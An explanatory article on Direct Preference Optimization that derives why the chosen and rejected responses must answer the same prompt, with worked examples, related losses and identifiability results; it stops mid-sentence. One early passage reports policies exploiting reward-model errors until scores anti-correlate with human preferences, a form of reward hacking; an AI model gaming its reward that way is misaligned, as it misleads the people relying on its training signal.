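# Why DPO needs both responses to answer the same prompt, and what can be done about it

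## How does DPO learn from a preference pair?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model to people's preferences. It trains on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model in two stages. DPO requires both responses in a pair to answer the same prompt because one term in its mathematics depends on the prompt but not on the response.

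Developers adopted DPO within months. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that it took groups until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that worked, after which a series of openly released models used the method. More recent examples are Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, all from 2025. Lambert thinks that DPO produces a good model but not the best one, and that most laboratories now have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models.

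### Prompts, responses and pairs

A prompt, written $x$, is the text that someone gives to a language model. A response, $y$, is the text that the model produces in reply. The model builds the response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole response:

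$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $T$ is the length of the response. A language model viewed as a probability distribution over all possible responses to each prompt is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Training makes some responses more probable and others less.

In an example from the documentation of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of an open-source training library, the prompt is "What color is the sky?" and the two responses are "It is blue." and "It is green." A labeller prefers the first. The two responses, with that label, are a preference pair. This is usually written $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen (winning) response, and $y_l$ is the rejected (losing) one.

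Few real pairs are so clear-cut. For its InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge responses to prompts such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Two sensible lists may differ only in tone. The contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Any two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time. Today, according to Lambert, a strong language model supplies the labels for most DPO training.

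### The older method: first a reward, then a policy

Since labellers disagree, a single label is only evidence of which response is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank chess players and sports teams from the results of their games, turns this into a probability. It assumes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good a response it is to its prompt, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

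$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(r_1-r_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$. The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If "It is blue." has a reward of 2 and "It is green." has a reward of 0, labellers should choose blue about 88% of the time. If the rewards were equal, they should choose each answer 50% of the time.

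Nobody observes the rewards themselves, so RLHF begins by estimating them. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to output a number for each prompt and response, and adjust it until its numbers make the recorded labels as probable as possible. In symbols, they minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data set. In the second stage they train the policy itself to earn a high reward, subject to a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before this stage, usually after it had learned from written demonstrations. The objective is

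$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence counts against the reward.

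*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the penalty, a policy can exploit the reward model's errors. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that optimising a summarising model harder against a reward model first improved its summaries and then made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Rafailov and colleagues add that it preserves variety, since an unrestrained policy might produce only a few high-scoring answers.

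The second stage takes the most computation because the policy has to generate fresh responses throughout training, the reward model has to score them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm has to turn the scores into updates. DPO avoids all of this by using an exact solution to the objective above.

### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so the reward and the penalty fit under a single average. Dividing by $\beta$ and reversing the sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

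$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{s(x,y)}\right]$$

where $s(x,y)$ is the response's probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The average is nearly a KL divergence between the policy and $s$. It falls short because $s$ is not a probability distribution: its values, over all possible responses, do not add up to one. Dividing them by their total repairs that. The total is the partition function,

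$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and the repaired distribution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence has its minimum, zero, exactly when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, provided that the policy can take any form. A real network can only approximate this flexibility. Rafailov and colleagues took this result from earlier work.

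In words, the optimal policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Imagine that only three responses to the sky question were possible, with invented rewards and $\beta=1$:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × $e^{r/\beta}$ | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is blue. | 0.50 | 2 | 3.69 | 0.81 |
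| It depends on the weather. | 0.20 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| It is green. | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The fourth column adds up to 4.54, which is $Z(x)$, and dividing each entry by $Z(x)$ gives the last column. A smaller $\beta$ makes the scaling stronger. The probability of "It is blue." would rise to 0.94 with $\beta=0.5$, but only to 0.58 with $\beta=5$.

Nobody can compute this sum for a real language model, because each additional token multiplies the number of possible responses by the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ responses of just 20 tokens, and each would need its own reward. Computing the sum token by token does not help, because the reward is assigned to the finished response and does not split into a separate factor for each token. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation, which makes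 the formula for $\pi^*$ hard to use directly.

### Reading the reward off the policy

Their way round the difficulty was to run the formula backwards. Instead of starting from a reward and looking for the best policy, one can start from a policy and ask for which reward it would be the best. Taking logarithms on both sides of the formula for $\pi^*$, solving for the reward and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

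$$r(x,y)=\underbrace{\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}}_{\text{implicit reward}}+\underbrace{\beta\log Z(x)}_{\text{prompt term}}$$

The implicit reward measures how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference model. It is positive if the policy has raised the response's probability and negative if it has lowered it. Computing it takes only one pass through each model. The prompt term still contains the sum $Z(x)$, which is impossible to compute. But *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) points out that $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. For a given reward function, reference model and $\beta$, it is the same for every response to that prompt.

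In the sky example, the implicit reward and the prompt term add up to the original reward. The probability of "It is blue." rose from 0.50 to 0.81, which gives an implicit reward of 0.49. Adding the prompt term, $\log 4.54$ or 1.51, gives the original reward of 2. For "It is green." the implicit reward is −1.51, so the total is 0, which is also its original reward.

### The loss and its gradient

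DPO puts this expression for the reward into the Bradley-Terry model. The prompt term cancels when both responses answer the same prompt, and only the implicit rewards remain. They depend on the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$ (where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters), and on the frozen reference model. With the logarithm of the ratio written as a difference, the implicit reward is

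$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward model's loss from the first stage of RLHF, with implicit rewards replacing the reward model's outputs. DPO therefore fits the labels and trains the policy in one step. When training begins, the policy and the reference model are usually the same, so both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted preference is 50%, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen response's implicit reward increases relative to the rejected response's.

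The gradient shows what a single pair does to the network:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so the second bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the implicit rewards rank the rejected response above the chosen one. The weight is 0.88 if the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 2, and 0.12 if the chosen response's is higher by 2, in which case the pair has little further effect.

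The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method that raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other without the weight. On a summarising task, the resulting model filled its output with the word "when". On the same task, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF. Those experiments used models of at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

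DPO pushes the chosen response up, but that response can still become less probable. The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, and the gap can widen while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Hugging Face says DPO typically widens the gap by making the rejected response less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied where the lost probability goes. They trained the small model OLMo-1B on single prompts to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more probable. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

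Razin and colleagues trace the effect to pairs whose responses have similar representations inside the network, and they largely prevented the damage by removing such pairs from the data. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to a loss that doesn't normalise the implicit reward, and proposes adding a term that conserves the total probability of the two responses.

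### What the data look like

A DPO data set is a table with three columns. In the format that Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* recommends, the sky example takes up one row:

| prompt | chosen | rejected |
|---|---|---|
| What color is the sky? | It is blue. | It is green. |

The training program computes four numbers from each row: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. The loss depends only on these numbers and $\beta$, which Rafailov and colleagues set to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarising. Because the reference model never changes, developers can compute its two numbers in advance and store them, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory use by about half.

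The same library has a format for unpaired data, where each row has a prompt, one response and a true-or-false label. A preference row has two responses but only one prompt, so it can't record a judgement that a good answer about the sky is better than a poor answer about careers.

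## Why must the chosen and rejected responses answer the same prompt?

DPO's loss leaves out the prompt terms, which is correct only if they cancel. They always cancel in a within-prompt comparison, where both responses answer the same prompt, but they generally don't in a cross-prompt comparison, where the responses answer different prompts. So although it would be easy to add a second prompt column to the table and give each response its own prompt, DPO's loss would then be wrong.

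### Subtracting the rewards

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Each reward is an implicit reward, $\hat r$, plus a prompt term. For two responses to the same prompt $x$, the subtraction is

$$\begin{aligned}
r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)&=\big[\hat r(x,y_w)+\beta\log Z(x)\big]-\big[\hat r(x,y_l)+\beta\log Z(x)\big]\\
&=\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)
\end{aligned}$$

Both brackets contain the same number, $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels in the subtraction whatever its value. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026), a paper on models that process images, shows the same subtraction inside the logistic function. Rafailov and colleagues use exponentials instead. The factor $Z(x)^\beta$ multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator of the Bradley-Terry fraction, so it cancels.

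Now let the chosen response answer prompt $x_1$ and the rejected response answer prompt $x_2$:

$$\begin{aligned}
r(x_1,y_w)-r(x_2,y_l)&=\big[\hat r(x_1,y_w)+\beta\log Z(x_1)\big]-\big[\hat r(x_2,y_l)+\beta\log Z(x_2)\big]\\
&=\hat r(x_1,y_w)-\hat r(x_2,y_l)+\beta\big[\log Z(x_1)-\log Z(x_2)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The last term vanishes only if the two partition functions are equal. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) write down this term in *Relative Preference Optimization*, for a method that compares responses across prompts. They observe that it reflects how well the reference model responds to one prompt compared with the other, but their loss leaves it out and relies on weighting the pairs instead.

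*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt term as a value function, which in reinforcement learning is an estimate of how much reward to expect from a given starting point. This fits the mathematics, because the term always lies between the average reward of the reference model's responses and the reward of the best one. So the leftover term is large when the reference model already answers one prompt much better than the other.

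The leftover term affects training even though it doesn't depend on the policy. A constant added to the loss would disappear when the loss is differentiated, but this term is inside the logistic function, where it changes the predicted preference and therefore the weight each pair gets in the gradient.

### Why the policy cannot make up for the missing term

Perhaps training could solve the problem by itself, if the policy learned higher implicit rewards on prompts that have better answers. It can't, because its probabilities have to add up to one for each prompt. Substituting the definition of the implicit reward gives

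$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=1$$

The left-hand side is the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. It equals 1 for every prompt and every policy, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. So if training raises the implicit reward of some responses to a prompt, it must lower that of others. It also follows that the average implicit reward of the reference model's responses is never above zero, however good they are.

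Suppose labellers came to rate every possible answer to one prompt 10 points higher. Each $e^{r/\beta}$ would grow by the same factor, and so would $Z(x)$, so neither the optimal policy nor the implicit rewards would change. The whole increase would go into the prompt term, which the loss omits.

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $f(x)$, and prove that equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policy. They also prove that exactly one reward function in each family of equivalent ones is the implicit reward of a policy. To see why there can't be two, suppose the implicit rewards of two policies differed by $f(x)$. One policy's probability for every response would then be $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ times the other's. Since each policy's probabilities add up to 1, that factor has to be 1, and $f(x)$ has to be 0.

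*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the implicit reward as identified only up to a constant that depends on the prompt. This is not a problem for DPO's original purpose, because the constant affects neither comparisons between responses to the same prompt nor the optimal policy. The constant does matter when a label compares responses to different prompts.

One could object that DPO should work even when the two responses answer different prompts. A language model ends in a softmax, which converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* points out that the model's own partition function is therefore 1 throughout training. If $Z$ is always 1, then $\log Z$ is always 0, so no extra term remains when the prompts differ.

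The premise is right about the partition function of the implicit reward, but labellers' choices reflect the reward $r$, whose partition function $Z$ can take any positive value. Cross-prompt DPO would be valid if labellers' rewards had the same $Z$ on every prompt, but there is no reason to expect this.

### A worked example

Suppose prompts A and B each have only two possible responses, which the reference model produces with equal probability. Let $\beta=1$. The responses to A have rewards of 2 and 0, and those to B have rewards of 5 and 4. Then $Z(A)=\tfrac12(e^2+e^0)=4.19$ and $Z(B)=\tfrac12(e^5+e^4)=101.5$. The prompt terms are the logarithms of these numbers.

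| Response | Reward | Prompt term | Implicit reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 2 | 1.434 | 0.566 | 0.88 |
| A, worse | 0 | 1.434 | −1.434 | 0.12 |
| B, better | 5 | 4.620 | 0.380 | 0.73 |
| B, worse | 4 | 4.620 | −0.620 | 0.27 |

For comparing answers to the same prompt, the implicit rewards are as good as the real ones. The two answers to A are 2 apart in both columns, and the two answers to B are 1 apart in both.

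B's worse answer has a reward of 4 and A's better answer has a reward of 2, so labellers prefer B's worse answer with probability $\sigma(2)=0.88$. Their implicit rewards are −0.620 and 0.566. The difference, called the margin, is −1.186, so DPO's predicted probability is only $\sigma(-1.186)=0.23$. Adding the leftover term, $4.620-1.434=3.186$, to the margin gives 2, the difference between the original rewards.

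The implicit rewards get the order wrong because they measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO's margin between two responses to a prompt is positive exactly when the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's is higher under the policy than under the reference model. B's worse answer competes with an even better one, so its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.27. A's better answer has a weak competitor, so its probability rises to 0.88. These changes don't show which of the two answers is better, because each answer was compared only with its own competitor.

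Suppose the policy is already optimal and a labeller correctly prefers B's worse answer to A's better one. DPO's gradient raises the probability of B's worse answer and lowers that of A's better one, with a weight of 0.77. Because each prompt has only two responses, B's better answer becomes less probable and A's worse answer becomes more probable, so the policy gets worse on both prompts even though the label is correct.

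In ordinary DPO, a single label also shifts an optimal policy, but the shifts cancel on average. They would cancel here too if the loss included the leftover term. Labellers would prefer B's answer 88% of the time and A's answer 12% of the time. With the term included, those labels would have weights of 0.12 and 0.88, so frequency times weight would be the same for both. Without it, the products are 0.67 and 0.03, so the policy keeps moving in the wrong direction.

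To predict the correct preference of 0.88, the policy would have to make B's worse answer $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as A's better one. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so A's better answer could have a probability of at most 0.14, far below the optimum of 0.88. Within-prompt pairs in the same data set would push the policy back toward the optimum, and training would end somewhere in between.

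A bigger network would not help, because the example already allows the policy to take any form. The Bradley-Terry model is not the cause either, since the labels follow it exactly. Wills and colleagues study a different problem, in which no set of rewards fits the preferences. For example, labellers might prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

Real models differ from the example in having an enormous number of possible responses, so a policy can often fit a cross-prompt label by taking probability from responses that are not in the data. It then predicts the label correctly, but the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ is still 1 on both prompts. The policy has fitted a difference in quality between prompts by changing which answers it gives, even though that difference is no reason to change them.

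### Other losses for pairs and rankings

DPO has many relatives, and several of them work with the same margin. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, show that one can write them all as a function $f$ of the difference between the two implicit rewards, $z=\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)$:

| Method | Loss $f(z)$ |
|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ |
| SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ |
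| IPO (Identity Preference Optimisation) | $(z-1)^2$ |

The choice of $f$ determines how heavily to penalise a given margin, but whether $z$ equals the difference between the rewards still depends on the cancellation. Tang and colleagues consider two responses to the same prompt, but they leave the prompt out of their notation for simplicity, so their formulas can look as if any two responses would do.

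SLiC's loss is zero once the margin reaches 1. The true difference between B's worse answer and A's better one is 2, so this pair should have no effect. But the difference in implicit rewards is −1.186, so the loss is 2.19 and the gradient is at full strength.

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) tested the original version on summaries of Reddit posts. This version compares the log-probabilities of the two responses directly, without subtracting a reference model's log-probabilities. A second term in the loss keeps the policy close to its starting point. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to rate single summaries as good or bad. That model could have scored summaries of different posts, but they used it to sort eight candidate summaries of the same post and took their pairs from those.

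IPO has a further reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) designed it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to prevent overfitting when labels are nearly unanimous. Its reward is a win rate, the probability that a labeller prefers the response to another one drawn at random. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) includes the prompt in this definition, which shows that both responses always answer the same prompt.

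Win rates within a prompt average exactly one half, since every win for one response is a loss for another. In the example, A's better answer has a win rate of 0.69 and B's worse answer has one of 0.38 (counting a draw against itself as half a win). IPO's reward therefore ranks these two answers in the wrong order, even before the partition function is considered. IPO's derivation removes the partition function by taking a ratio of two probabilities, as DPO does. Azar and colleagues state that their arguments apply to one context at a time.

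Labellers sometimes rank a whole list of responses, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to such rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best response on the list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With $K$ responses numbered from best to worst, the probability of a ranking is

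$$p(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of DPO from this formula. The factor $Z(x)^\beta$ appears in each numerator and in every term of each denominator, so it cancels if all the responses in the list answer the same prompt. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses the same cancellation for groups of responses sampled from a single prompt.

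A mixed list has the same problem as a mixed pair. If labellers ranked all four answers from the example together, they would put B's better answer first 70% of the time and A's better answer first 3.5% of the time. The implicit rewards alone predict 37% and 44%.

### Does SimPO escape the restriction?

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) has no reference model, and its formula contains no partition function. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define the reward as the average log-probability of the response's tokens, multiplied by a constant:

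$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The loss is the same as DPO's except that the chosen response's reward has to exceed the rejected response's by a target margin, $\gamma$. Meng and colleagues wanted the reward to match the quantity that guides generation. They found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own.

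There is no prompt term in SimPO because Meng and colleagues chose the reward directly, without deriving it from an objective. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supply a derivation. They replace the penalty for leaving the reference model with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The optimal policy is then proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, and solving for the reward gives

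$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)+\alpha\log Z(x),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) had already derived the same optimal policy and partition function. Its derivation includes the prompt term that SimPO leaves out, and that term cancels only if both responses answer the same prompt. On this account, the restriction also applies to SimPO, but the omission hides it. With $\alpha=1$, the two-prompt example still has the same optimal probabilities. The log-probabilities of B's worse answer and A's better one are −1.31 and −0.13, and their difference is again −1.19.

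Çağatan and Akgün say that SimPO's division by length and target margin are practical additions that do not follow from the derivation. Dividing by length means that the exponentiated rewards no longer add up to exactly one. This arguably gives SimPO some freedom to score one prompt's answers above another's.

But the average log-probability measures how predictable the wording is. Suppose the tokens of "It is blue." have a typical probability of 0.9, and those of an excellent list of career ideas 0.5, because a good list could take so many forms. With $\beta=2$, within the range Meng and colleagues recommend, SimPO's reward for the sky answer is higher by 1.18 for reasons unrelated to quality. DPO removes much of this effect by subtracting the reference model's log-probability, so SimPO is, if anything, less suited than DPO to comparing answers across prompts.

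The same caution applies to anyone who uses a trained policy to score responses. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests how well reward models hold up under perturbed conditions, gives a formula for scoring with DPO-trained models. When the reference model is missing, the paper sets $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to 1, so the score depends only on the policy's probability. It says one can ignore the partition function when comparing responses to the same prompt.

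### Why a separate reward model is different

The reward model in RLHF is not subject to the normalisation constraint. As Rafailov and colleagues describe it, developers usually take the fine-tuned language model and add a layer that outputs a single number. These numbers do not have to add up to a fixed total. A reward model can assign 2 and 0 to the answers to A and 5 and 4 to the answers to B, and it then correctly predicts a probability of 0.88 that B's worse answer is preferred to A's better one. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero, but they do this to reduce variance, not because the network requires it.

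So a reward model can fit cross-prompt labels. It could not learn from within-prompt labels alone that B's answers are better than A's, because adding 100 to the scores of both of B's answers would leave the training loss unchanged.

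## What can comparisons within one prompt never show?

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can show which answer is better and by how much, but not how good the answers are as a group. No amount of within-prompt data can reveal this shared part of the reward, called the prompt's level, whether the data are used to train a policy or a separate reward model.

### Equivalent rewards

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $f(x)$. Equivalent functions form a class. They can assign different reward levels to the same prompt, but they agree on the gap between any two answers to it. Three results in the DPO paper explain why DPO only needs to identify the class, not a particular function in it.

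Lemma 1 states that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. Adding $f(x)$ to the rewards multiplies every exponential in the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce formulas by $e^{f(x)}$, which cancels just as $Z(x)^\beta$ does.

Lemma 2 states that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy, because dividing by $Z(x)$ removes the common factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$.

By Theorem 1, every class contains the implicit reward of some policy, provided that the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward function in the class gives the implicit reward of that function's optimal policy. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the result is still in the class. DPO can therefore represent any within-prompt preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

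Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt also adds 100 to the prompt term, but changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. Labellers would give the same labels whether they thought both answers were excellent or terrible.

For the Bradley-Terry model, the converse of Lemma 1 is also true. The logistic function gives a different probability for every gap in reward, so two reward functions that predict the same preferences for all pairs of answers to a prompt must agree on all the gaps and can differ only by a constant for that prompt. Even perfect knowledge of within-prompt preferences would therefore determine only the reward function's equivalence class.

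### A separate island for each prompt

Statisticians know this problem from sports, where a player corresponds to an answer together with its prompt, and a match to a comparison. In 1957 L. R. Ford Jr. gave the condition under which match results determine a unique set of Bradley-Terry scores: however the players are divided into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this using a graph with an arrow from the winner of each match to the loser. The condition holds if one can follow arrows from any player to any other. The scores are still unique only after fixing one overall constant, for example by making them add up to zero.

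Within-prompt data always fail this test. If all the answers to one prompt go in the first group and everything else goes in the second, no comparison links the two groups. The graph therefore has at least one disconnected part for each prompt, and each part has its own free constant. With 10,000 prompts, requiring all the scores to add up to zero fixes one constant and leaves at least 9,999 undetermined. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021), which Rafailov and colleagues cite on this point, assumes a connected graph.

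Most preference data fail Ford's condition within each prompt too. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that data sets usually compare each response only once. That gives $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, but estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N\log N$. By contrast, a public contest between 130 language models collected more than 1.7 million comparisons. Reward models work despite the sparse data because they compute each score from features of the prompt and response, so what they learn from one pair carries over to others.

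Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the idea of connectivity to such models. Take any two reward functions $f$ and $g$ that the model could learn, and write $\Delta f$ for the gap that $f$ assigns to a pair. The connectivity is the smallest possible value of

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_y\big[f(x,y)-g(x,y)\big]}$$

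When connectivity is low, two functions can disagree about a prompt's answers while the comparisons in the data barely distinguish them. The bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to the connectivity.

The denominator includes only variation among answers to the same prompt. If it also included variation between prompts, two functions that differed only in their levels would give a ratio of zero, and the bound would be infinite. So the guarantee covers gaps within prompts, and extending it to levels requires further assumptions.

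In one experiment, Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety, had the lowest connectivity to the test data and gave 74.8% accuracy. Pairs from SHP had about 18 times that connectivity and gave 78.4%. UltraFeedback's own training pairs gave the highest accuracy, 82.2%. They had lower connectivity than SHP's pairs but larger gaps between rewards.

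### Matched groups in medicine

Epidemiologists create the same kind of islands on purpose. Suppose they pair each lung cancer patient with a healthy neighbour from the same street and record how much each person smokes, $z$. They model a person's log-odds of illness as $\alpha+wz$, where $\alpha$ is an intercept for the street and $w$ is the effect of smoking. Given that exactly one of the two neighbours is ill, the probability that it is the first is

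$$\frac{e^{\alpha+wz_1}}{e^{\alpha+wz_1}+e^{\alpha+wz_2}}=\sigma\big(w(z_1-z_2)\big)$$

This method is conditional logistic regression, and its formula is the Bradley-Terry model with $\alpha+wz$ as the reward. The intercept $\alpha$ cancels, as the prompt term does. The study can estimate the effect of smoking, but it can't show which streets are unhealthy, or whether living near a factory matters if both neighbours live equally near it. It can show whether smoking does more harm on some streets than on others, because that changes the difference between neighbours. Similarly, within-prompt pairs can show that labellers care more about brevity in factual answers than in stories, but not that they are happier with the factual answers.

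The cancellation is an advantage as well as a limitation. Matching keeps a polluted street from making smoking look more harmful than it is, and within-prompt comparison keeps an easy prompt from making its answers look better than they are. But a group whose members all have the same outcome contributes nothing. HelpSteer, a data set of individually rated responses, has 378 validation prompts with four rated responses each, and for 57 of them all four responses have the same rating. Those ratings don't help to rank the four responses, but they could still show that the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another.

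### Does the policy need the level?

Comparisons within one prompt can't reveal a term $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, but by Lemma 2, adding such a term to the rewards doesn't change the optimal policy. A language model has to answer whatever prompt it receives, and even if every possible answer is poor, it should still give the best of them. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that any of the reward functions that differ only by such a term will do. This holds even for a network too small to represent the optimal policy, because adding $f(x)$ to the rewards adds the same amount to the RLHF objective whatever the policy does.

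Rafailov and colleagues explain that in RLHF, a prompt's overall reward level doesn't change the best policy but can make the training updates noisy. Developers therefore subtract an estimate of that level, such as the reward of a human-written answer to the same prompt, a correction that DPO doesn't need.

A paper from May 2026 questions whether DPO finds RLHF's optimal policy at all. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods have equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the data satisfies

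$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

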